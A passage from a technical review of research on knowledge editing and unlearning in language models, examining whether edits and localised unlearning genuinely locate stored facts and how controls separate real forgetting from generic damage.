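*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change in their outputs as small as possible.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

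As a control, Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer and token position. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had pointed. This is a much better control than a comparison with a few random layers, but it compares only averages across facts, so it can't show whether a fact that tracing places in layer 10, say, is easiest to edit there. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 is little evidence of which layer held the fact before.

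### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and similar methods usually edit. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in editing success the tracing effect and the choice of layer could each explain.

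| Used to predict the success of a ROME edit | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

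A ceiling effect accounts for some of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and they redefined the task in four ways. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance was still unexplained.

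Knowing a fact's location didn't help with two of the redefined tasks, erasing the fact and strengthening it, though it ought to have. The clearest positive result came from "fact forcing", which trains the model to give the right answer even when noise obscures the subject. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3 extra points of variance on this task, a small but statistically significant amount. The task has little practical use, and it resembles tracing more than the other tasks do.

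Tracing may still identify the right token. ROME works better on average when it edits at the last token of the subject, as tracing suggests, although none of these studies tested this for each fact separately. A fixed default layer seems to work as well as one chosen by tracing, or better. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used ROME to edit moral judgements at an editing toolkit's default layer and skipped tracing.

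### When the control gets a worse edit

While the experiments on facts compared layers, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) compared attention heads and studied a trait, truthfulness. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

They first followed an existing method. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones using the head's output, and they chose the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. The edit added a vector to each chosen head's output. This vector pointed from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average output on truthful ones. Other models then graded the answers for truthfulness and for informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

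Editing the 16 chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random heads, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison used only 16 random sets, so a Monte Carlo p-value could not have been below 1/17, or about 0.06. The reported value must therefore depend on further assumptions about how the scores vary. Still, many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, and by the usual standards this would be a convincing localisation claim.

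But the random control heads also received worse edits, so the comparison did not test the choice of heads alone. The classifier and the edit both relied on the same difference between truthful and untruthful activations. In a head where the classifier does badly, that difference is mostly noise, so the edit pushes the head in a more or less arbitrary direction.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. In each layer, the edit adds

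(*a* · *o*) × Σ *W*ₕ*b*ₕ, summed over the chosen heads *h*,

to the residual stream. Here *o* is the joined output of all the heads in the layer, *b*ₕ is the vector added to head *h*, and *W*ₕ is the part of the output projection that belongs to that head. The vector *a* sets the strength of the edit for each input. They trained *a* and *b* on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question, so that the model came to favour the truthful one. As an upper limit, they ran similar training with no restriction on the heads.

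With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the unrestricted version, but the random heads that had failed before often did just as well. Without that comparison, the chosen heads' success would have made the case for localisation look even stronger. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the unrestricted version. None of the five had an accurate classifier. If the sample is typical, around 200 of the model's heads could each match the unrestricted version alone.

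A single-head edit can still use information from the other 31 heads in its layer, because the restriction applies to *b*, which determines where the edit writes, and not to *a*, which reads the output of every head. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with how the model judges answers it is given. These results cover only one trait in one fairly small model.

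This doesn't mean truthfulness is located in 200 heads. A trained edit may be strong enough to produce the behaviour from almost any site, and because so many sites can pass this test, it can't distinguish between them. It might be more informative to measure how large an edit each site needs to produce the same improvement, or how much the edit disturbs unrelated predictions.

Training the control too little can create the same false impression. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues searched for neurons that matter for a whole dataset instead of a single fact. They then trained either those neurons or the same number of random ones in Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on a test of recognising emotions in text, after one and ten passes through the training data.

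| Neurons trained | GSM8K, 1 pass | GSM8K, 10 passes | Emotion, 1 pass | Emotion, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 23.4 | 26.3 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Random | 0.0 | 23.8 | 14.0 | 26.8 |

Only the chosen neurons seem able to learn mathematics after one pass, but the gap has almost gone after ten. On the emotion test the gap remained large, so the choice of neurons seems to matter there. The mathematics scores may not reflect much mathematics, however, because Huang and colleagues describe the task as partly multiple choice, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

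They conclude that capabilities can be localised even though individual facts can't. Their ablations don't support this for mathematics. The intact Llama-2-7B scored 0% on GSM8K, so removing the "mathematics" neurons could not lower the score. Removing them did lower accuracy on two sentiment tests by 16 and 37 points, about as much as removing the neurons found with emotion data (14 and 36 points).

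Poor settings have also distorted comparisons between editing methods. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) studied edits that teach a model a whole passage of text. In earlier work on Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned models' answers scored only about 40 out of 100 for similarity to the intended text. One version of fine-tuning had computed the training loss on just the final token. With better settings, fine-tuning scored almost 100, compared with 82 for ROME, and beat nearly every specialised method on the overall measures.

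### Side effects that the first tests missed

An edit is better evidence for a location if it changes one fact and leaves the rest of the model alone. The first tests of this were very lenient. Meng and colleagues used one that asked the edited model about a single unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods, including some that did obvious harm elsewhere. Meng and colleagues recognised that the test was insensitive and built a harder one, CounterFact, which asks about subjects similar to the edited one.

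Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that CounterFact still missed many edit failures. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT-2-medium also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre first. Their version of the benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore states the edited fact before each question about another subject. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the one inserted by the edit.

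| Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because it tends to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the prompt. It is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of the edit. The model edited with ROME scored 4 points below that baseline on the original benchmark and 30 points below it on CounterFact+.

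Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests of edits with longer texts. Earlier studies had checked for side effects with MMLU, where accuracy changed by no more than about 1.2% whichever method they used. Xiong and colleagues instead compared the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after an edit, and found large differences. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the overlap in Llama-3-8B was 48 after a ROME edit and 50 after the best fine-tuning. An answer with different wording isn't necessarily worse, so these figures don't directly measure damage. But they show that a stable MMLU score doesn't mean an edit has left the rest of the model unchanged.

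Side effects too small to detect after one edit could also accumulate. If each edit raised perplexity by 0.1% and the increases compounded, 1,000 edits in a row would multiply it by 2.7. A benchmark that restores the original model before each edit can't detect this.

### Overriding a fact and locating it

These results are evidence against using edits to prove where a fact is stored, but they don't prove that causal tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose layer 16 adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" when the model reads about the Louvre, and an edit makes layer 6 add 12 to the logit of "Rome". The model will answer "Rome" even though the original fact is still in layer 16, where tracing would have found it.

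Some of the side effects fit this explanation. In the Louvre example, the edit raised the model's highest logit considerably, which suggests that it added a strong signal for "Rome" rather than just replacing "Paris" with "Rome". Niu and colleagues found that old associations often survive an edit. After ROME had changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Across their tests, edits that almost always worked on the original prompt carried over to a related form of the answer, such as "linguist" for "linguistics", about half the time, and to the reversed statement only about a quarter of the time. The result for reversed statements is weaker evidence of overriding, because Meng and colleagues think that models store the two directions separately and that changing both takes two edits.

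Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with the override hypothesis. Later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. It is therefore surprising that an edit can insert a fact at so many different points and still work.

Suppose an edit in layer 6 changes a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". A researcher could test whether the MLP block where tracing found the original answer still supplies "Paris" by ablating that block. If it does, the ablation should lower the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by more than ablating a block in an untraced layer does, with both ablations matched on general loss. If the two ablations have the same effect, either the original answer was never in the traced block or the edit stopped the block from supplying it. Running both ablations on the unedited model would distinguish these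 cases.

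## How do unlearning studies tell forgetting from damage?

Generic damage is harder to rule out in unlearning than in editing. An edit has to make the model give a new answer, but unlearning only has to stop it from giving certain answers, which breaking the model would also do.

Researchers test an unlearned model on both a forget set and a retain set. This exposes a completely broken model, but most results are harder to interpret because stronger unlearning usually lowers both scores. Suppose a model scores 5% on the forget set and 40% on the retain set after one method, and 20% and 70% after another. The first method may be better at removing knowledge, or it may just have done more damage.

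### How unlearning breaks a model

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers.

Other methods are designed to limit the damage. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) makes forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, with updates that shrink as the answers' probability falls. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction while keeping those for retain-set text close to their original values. Some researchers confine the training to chosen parameters.

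Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained models on all the authors and then tried to make them forget some. They scored each model by the share of an answer it could complete without help. For example, a model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to get the other 15 right scores 0.75.

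Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.77 on the authors it was meant to forget, who made up 5% of the data, and 0.83 on other authors. Gradient ascent and RMU reduced both scores to zero, while NPO reduced them to 0.09 and 0.50. Comparing only the forget scores would therefore favor gradient ascent and RMU, even though they also eliminated the model's performance on other authors.

### Blending the old and new weights

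To compare the methods fairly, Wang and colleagues weakened each one until it did about the same harm to retained knowledge. They did this by model mixing, which takes a weighted average of the weights before and after unlearning:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ(original) + α θ(unlearned).

If a weight was 2.0 before unlearning and 3.0 after, α = 0.3 gives 2.3. For Llama-2-7B, the goal was to find the largest α that kept at least 90% of the original retain score. The score falls fairly steadily as α rises, so the search could halve the range at each step. It started at 0.5, then moved to 0.25 if the retain score was too low or 0.75 if it was high enough, and so on.

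Suppose a model scores 0.8 on both the forget set and the retain set. Method A lowers the forget score to 0 and the retain score to 0.1, while method B lowers them to 0.1 and 0.6. To bring the retain score back to 0.72, A might need α = 0.1, which leaves a forget score of 0.7, while B might need α = 0.6, which leaves 0.3. B would then have removed more of the target knowledge for the same damage, although A had the lower forget score at first.

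Something similar happened to gradient ascent in the TOFU experiment. The table also includes a version of gradient ascent that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Method | Forget score, before mixing | Retain score, before mixing | Forget score, after mixing | Retain score, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
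| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Gradient ascent fell from a tie for first place to last place. Once the model could again reproduce the answers it was meant to retain, it could also reproduce nearly all the answers it had seemed to forget.

This works like a loss-matched ablation, except that the researchers weaken the intervention instead of strengthening a control. The match was loose, however. Three of the four methods in the table fell short of the target retain score of about 0.745, so they could be applied slightly more aggressively than gradient ascent. This probably can't explain the difference between 0.70 and 0.10, but it could change the ranking of methods with closer scores.

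The ranking also depended on the data and the settings. When the models had to forget only 1% of the data, gradient ascent did better than NPO after mixing (0.13 against 0.25). For gradient difference, the researchers tried eight weights on the retain-set loss, from 1 to 100. In the 5% experiment, its forget score after mixing varied from 0.09 to 0.74. They chose a weight of 2 for all experiments, which gave a score of 0.34 in this one. With a weight of 4, the method would have narrowly ranked first.

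Mixing equalised the damage only on questions about other invented authors, so two mixed models with the same retain score could still differ greatly in mathematics or coding.

### People no model was taught about

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) set limits on damage in advance and also measured how much of the remaining effect was generic. Kaleem taught GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B the birthplaces of 108 invented people, using 12 real cities, and then tried to make the models forget 48 of them. A model qualified at the first check where it met all three conditions:

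1. It gave the right city for at most 15% of prompts about the forgotten people.
2. Its accuracy on the other 60 people was at least 80% of what it had been.
3. Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times what it had been.

Few models qualified, and none trained with gradient difference did. In Qwen3, that method had raised perplexity by 40% by the time it cut accuracy on the forgotten people to 8%. RMU failed in GPT-2 and barely qualified in Qwen3 after Kaleem extended its training. NPO qualified in two of three runs in GPT-2. In Qwen3, it qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35, and then all three runs did. One of those runs had raised perplexity by only 6%, so qualifying models could still differ considerably in general damage.

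Kaleem then compared the qualifying models with a reference model trained the same way but without the 48 forgotten people. Another 48 invented people, each with an assigned birthplace, served as a control. No model had learned anything about them, so any change in the answers about them had to be a side effect of unlearning.

Let *F* be the average log probability of the right city for the forgotten people, and *U* the same average for the untaught people. The part of the change that is specific to the forgotten people is

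[*F*(unlearned) − *F*(reference)] − [*U*(unlearned) − *U*(reference)].

In one GPT-2 run, *F* was 23.7 nats lower than in the reference model and *U* was 15.9 nats lower, so the specific fall was 7.8 nats.

| Model and method | Fall for untaught people (nats) | Further fall for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO, two runs | 15.9 and 16.8 | 7.8 and 9.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO, three runs | 10.0 to 14.6 | 13.2 to 31.5 |
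| Qwen3, RMU, one run | 1.2 | 6.7 |

In GPT-2, about two-thirds of the apparent forgetting was generic damage. In Qwen3, generic damage accounted for 30% to 43% of the apparent forgetting with NPO and a much smaller share with RMU, where the fall for untaught people was not clearly different from zero.

The perplexity limit did not prevent this damage. A fall of 16 nats divides a probability by about nine million, yet GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary sentences had risen by no more than 20%. The damage may have been generic across people but confined to one kind of question. NPO may have trained the model to avoid city names in prompts about birthplaces unless the prompt named one of the retained people. This change would rarely show up in ordinary sentences, but it does in prompts about untaught people.

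Even the specific part of the fall is not quite forgetting. A model that never learned where someone was born would not be expected to rank the right city far below the others, so an unlearned model that does has probably learned to avoid that answer. All the qualifying models ranked the right city lower than the reference model did.

To see which tests could detect hidden knowledge, Kaleem also ran unlearning on copies of the models with their lower layers frozen. These copies stopped giving the right cities, although their lower layers still encoded them. We can score each test by how often one forgotten person's result from such a copy is higher than another's from the reference model, counting ties as half. A test that can't distinguish the two models should score about 50%. Accuracy scored 52% to 55%, while a simple classifier that tried to read the city from the final layer's activations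 scored 81% to 89%.

The classifier found little or no trace of the cities in the models unlearned with NPO and RMU. But when Kaleem retrained those models on half of the people they had been made to forget, their accuracy on the other half rose more than the reference model's did, which suggests they still held knowledge that the classifier had missed.

Kaleem also tested a simple rule that counts a change as specific if activations for forgotten people move at least 1.5 times as far as activations for untaught people. In GPT-2, a mathematical method removed all the information about the cities that a linear classifier could use, but it failed the rule because the ratio never exceeded 1.40. In Qwen3, a model passed even though its lower 27 layers still held the facts. The distance that activations move is evidently a poor indicator of which information they have lost.

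### How good a standard is a retrained model?

A model retrained without the forget set shows what the original would have been like without those data. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most experiments use small models and facts that researchers added after the original training. Even then, retraining can produce different models, so there is no single target for comparison.

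Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When they repeated the retraining without the forget set, the loss on one fact in ten differed between repeats by more than 0.82 nats in the most consistent model family and more than 2.92 nats in the least consistent. An unlearned model that differs from the retrained reference model by less than this may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

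A fixed limit on damage can also fail models that were never damaged. Yang and Yeung initially required the loss on retained facts to be no more than 0.5 nats. The original models, which had not unlearned anything, failed this test in 41 of 45 cases because they had never learned the facts that well. Limits set relative to the original model, such as Kaleem's, avoid this problem.

A close match to the reference can be misleading if the test repeats the wording used in training. Yang and Yeung found candidates that matched the reference well on that wording. On new wordings, these candidates' loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, so they retained much of what they seemed to have forgotten. Kaleem describes this as the same phenomenon as the very low probabilities in the birthplace experiment, but the two results are opposites, because a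 lower loss means a higher probability.

Yang and Yeung also used untaught facts as a control. They ranked the changes in loss on forgotten and untaught facts together and tested whether the forgotten facts had unusually small changes, a sign that the model still retained them. With four facts of each kind, the p-value could not fall below 1/70, or about 0.014. They were testing up to 20 candidates at once, which required a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, so the test could not reject any candidate, however much it retained. With 16 untaught facts, the lowest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 candidates. Untaught facts are easy to add because they require no training.

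Facts a model was never taught are a poor standard for forgetting when the model can infer the forgotten answers from what it retains. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forget set had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on comparable new questions. Yang and Yeung attribute the lower loss to the style of the answers, which the model could learn from the remaining authors. If researchers required an unlearned model to have as high a loss on the forgotten answers as on the new ones, even a perfectly retrained model would fail, and any method that passed would have done more than undo the training.

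### Damage close to the forgotten topic

The retain test matters as much as the reference model. Many studies use MMLU, but a badly damaged model can still score well on it.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3-Mini. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 57.2%, but accuracy on questions about related subjects that the model should still have been able to answer fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%. Another model, used as a judge, almost never rated the unlearned model's general answers above the original's. Singh and colleagues advise against using MMLU to measure how useful a model still is, because a model can choose an option in MMLU without being able to write a sentence.

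MMLU detects some failures. In an experiment with historical facts and a Llama model, gradient ascent reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.4%, about the level of guessing. Gradient difference reduced MMLU accuracy by only 2 points, but it reduced accuracy on related questions from 60.1% to 46.8%.

Damage can also appear only when a harmless question comes close to the forgotten topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Zephyr-7B after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They asked the model MMLU questions alone, and then with a question from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, before each one.

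| Test | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU question alone | 58.1% | 56.5% |
| MMLU question after a hazardous one | 55.9% | 29.5% |

The extra question barely affected the original model, so the question's length and format can't explain the fall. In another example, the unlearned model could name the pigment that makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" when a harmless preface mentioned biosecurity.

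A model that had never learned about dangerous pathogens would have no reason to fail an algebra question that came after a mention of them. If an unlearned model does fail, this is better described as damage that certain topics trigger than as forgetting, even though one might want a model to stop working when a hazardous topic comes up.

Ling and colleagues also showed that the usual scores can miss this damage. They compared their own method, which moves activations for forget-set text towards nearby activations for retain-set text, with a version that moves them away. The two versions scored almost the same on the biology part of WMDP (29.3% and 29.5%) and on MMLU (56.6% and 57.1%). But on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous one, their method scored 43.0% and the other version scored 24.0%.

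Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to address the same concern, but its main result is harder to interpret. They joined a question the model should no longer be able to answer to one it should, and measured how much of the original model's answer to the second question the unlearned model still gave. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter or a set of famous people, the score was usually between a quarter and a half of what it was when they asked the second question alone. But they don't report how the original model scored on the joined questions. It might also have scored lower, by answering the second question more briefly or in different words, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning.

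A second test in BLUR separates the methods. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term from the forget set, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for a model unlearned with RMU. It rose slightly with gradient ascent, from 57.8% to 58.5%, perhaps because that method had made the inserted terms so unlikely that the model could rule out an option. A single test of neighbouring knowledge can therefore make one method look better than another.

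A retain test is also less informative if the unlearning method trained on similar questions. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They removed knowledge of certain real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, while training on others that the model should retain. After unlearning with the gradient difference method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on fill-in-the-blank questions about new images of the retained subjects rose from 40.4% to 54.6%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects fell from 72.3% to 48.5%.

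The same model's accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subjects fell from 79.9% to zero. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the model had either learned to avoid the right option or stopped giving valid answers.

Chew and colleagues also plotted the fall in forget scores against the fall in retain scores for every setting they tried. Before tuning, many settings of the nine methods lowered both scores by about the same amount, as generic damage would. After tuning, the best methods lowered the forget score much more than the retain score. Two methods swapped ranks when the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so a poor result may be due to poorly chosen settings.

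### Facts that are unusually easy to remove

The models learned the TOFU data, Kaleem's birthplaces and Yang and Yeung's invented facts shortly before researchers tried to remove them. Researchers can therefore train a reference model without this material, but because the models learned it recently, forgetting it may look less damaging than forgetting older knowledge would.

Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks, which their models could already identify, with invented ones that they had just trained the models on. With the unlearning method NPO, performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the training data, but declined much more slowly on the real ones. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, partly because some removed almost nothing and others ruined the model. The real and invented subjects may also differ in other ways,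 such as how many different images of each the model was trained on.

They offer a mathematical reason to expect a difference. If a model has just learned some facts, restoring its earlier weights removes them without harming anything it knew before. Older knowledge offers no such shortcut. Suppose the model's score on the target has to fall by γ, and let *K* be the most that this score can change per unit of change in the weights. The weights must then move by at least γ/*K*. Under certain assumptions, the loss of retained performance is at least

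μγ²/(2*K*²) − εγ/*K*.

Here μ describes how quickly harm to retained knowledge builds up as the weights move, and ε limits how much a small change could improve retained knowledge at first. If ε is close to zero, forgetting twice as much quadruples the minimum harm. But the proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms retained knowledge, which is close to its conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong.

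Researchers can teach the forget set and the retain set together, so that the shortcut of restoring the earlier weights removes both. When Yang and Yeung restored the weights after such training, the loss on retained facts was 6.6, compared with 2.4 in the retrained reference. Kaleem also taught both sets together, and gradient difference could not remove even these recent facts within the limits on damage. Both experiments used small models, and neither shows how much damage would come from removing something a model learned early in training from thousands of documents.

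## Does unlearning work better when confined to the right parameters?

Unlearning damages a model when it changes weights that retained knowledge also depends on. Localised unlearning tries to limit this damage by finding the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and changing only those. But changing fewer weights may do less damage whichever weights they are. To show that the choice of weights matters, researchers have to get better results from changing the chosen weights than from changing an equal number of others.

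### Choosing what to update

Localised unlearning has two parts, as Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, define it. A localisation strategy produces a mask *m*, which has a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each that may not. An unlearning algorithm then calculates its usual update *u* and applies it only where the mask is 1:

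θ(new) = θ − η(*m* ⊙ *u*).

Here η is the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Confining unlearning to selected parameters worked well in image classifiers. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset the parameters that seemed most critical to the forget set and then retrained them. On three datasets, this gave better unlearning scores than methods that change every parameter. Choosing parameters without considering the forget set led to either too little forgetting or too much damage. But a classifier only has to assign labels, so the result may not carry over to models that write text.

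### Attribution scores and random regions

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the idea in language models, using TOFU's invented authors. They treated the output of an MLP block as a sum

Σ *aᵢvᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the output of neuron *i* and the "value vector" *vᵢ* holds the weights that carry this output onwards. They scored every value vector with three existing methods:

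- Activations multiplies the size of *aᵢ* on forget-set text by the length of *vᵢ*.
- MemFlex looks for vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE multiplies each weight by its forget-set gradient and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retained knowledge.

They then ran NPO on the top 10% of vectors for each method, and on three random sets of the same size. To compare whole trade-offs instead of single results, they mixed each unlearned model with the original in steps of 5% and plotted retention against forgetting. The area under this curve would be 1 if the model forgot everything in the forget set and lost nothing else. They also measured forget quality at the point where the model kept 95% of its original utility. Forget quality compares the model with one that never saw the forget set, and values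 closer to zero are better. Before unlearning, it was −20.37 for Llama and −21.10 for OLMo.

| Vectors updated | Llama-3.1-8B, area | Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality | OLMo-2-7B, area | OLMo-2-7B, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

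The random vectors did best in every column. Some gaps are too small to mean much, such as the 0.004 between WAGLE and random vectors in Llama, but none of the three methods showed any benefit.

Lee and colleagues tried three variations with WAGLE in Llama. When they updated only 5% of the vectors, or replaced NPO with RMU, WAGLE beat random vectors by about 0.005 in area but had worse forget quality. In the third variation, they reproduced WAGLE's original setting, which updates 80% of individual weights, and random weights again did slightly better. This comparison is weak because a random 80% of the weights contains about 80% of the weights that WAGLE picks.

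### Planting knowledge in known places

The scores may have picked the wrong parameters, or it may not matter which parameters an unlearning method changes. To find out which, researchers need to know where the knowledge is, and attribution methods can't establish that. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one attribution method against another is circular, since it shows only whether the two agree. Planting avoids this problem because researchers choose some weights and train new facts into those weights alone, so they know the location in advance.

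In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) planted memorised sequences in a model by fine-tuning a small share of the neurons in each layer, then tested whether localisation methods could find those neurons. In a second benchmark, they removed the neurons that each method linked to a memorised sequence. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contributed to memorisation, but removing them often affected other memorised sequences too.

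Lee and colleagues used planting to test unlearning itself:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the authors it should retain. This model served as the reference, since it had never seen the forget set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on the vectors that held the planted facts (the "oracle") and once on an equal number of other vectors.

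Two models, four unlearning methods and two measures gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five runs. The oracle did better in nine and the random vectors in seven, and no p-value was below 0.31. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007. Five runs can't rule out a small advantage for the oracle, but they make a large one unlikely.

This is surprising because the oracle could have recovered the reference model exactly by restoring the planted vectors to their values from step 1. Ordinary unlearning methods don't train the vectors toward those values, since they train only on the model's final answers or on its activations in one layer. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct method, training the output of every MLP block to match the reference model's. The random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted vectors could.

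For example, suppose two neurons output 2 and 4 on a question about a forgotten author, and the first neuron's value vector adds 3 to the right answer's logit per unit of output, for a total of 6. Unlearning can reduce that 3 to zero, or it can make the second neuron's vector subtract 1.5 per unit. Both changes lower the logit by 6. The second change would do harm on any question where only the second neuron is active. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 value vectors, and a random tenth of them probably includes many combinations that are active on nearly the same questions as the planted ones.

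Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. Wang and Veitch found much the same for truthfulness, where trained edits to many different heads worked equally well.

### Personal data in random weights

The LACUNA experiments give more support to localised unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal data of invented people in two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. During training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups then formed the forget set, and the other three formed the retain set.

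The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfectly precise one scores 1. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

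| Method | AUC | Forgotten tokens still correct | Retained tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

AlphaEdit is related to ROME, and SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that can change any weight. The oracle runs gradient difference but can change only the forget groups' weights, so its high AUC follows from that restriction.

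AlphaEdit and MemFlex could not have scored much above an AUC of 0.500, whichever matrices they chose. They edit whole matrices or modules, but the planted weights are scattered at random, so every large matrix contains nearly the same share of them. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the edited modules and found it no better, so the methods did not pick out the planted weights there either. But these results don't show that the methods would miss knowledge that is naturally concentrated in a few layers.

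The oracle also resisted relearning better. Boglioni and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on other people's data, then queried it about 100 forgotten people up to 200 times each. The oracle output the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted just as well for phone and driving licence numbers. SimNPO's AUC was barely above chance for these as well, so a method can evidently withstand this attack without targeting the right weights.

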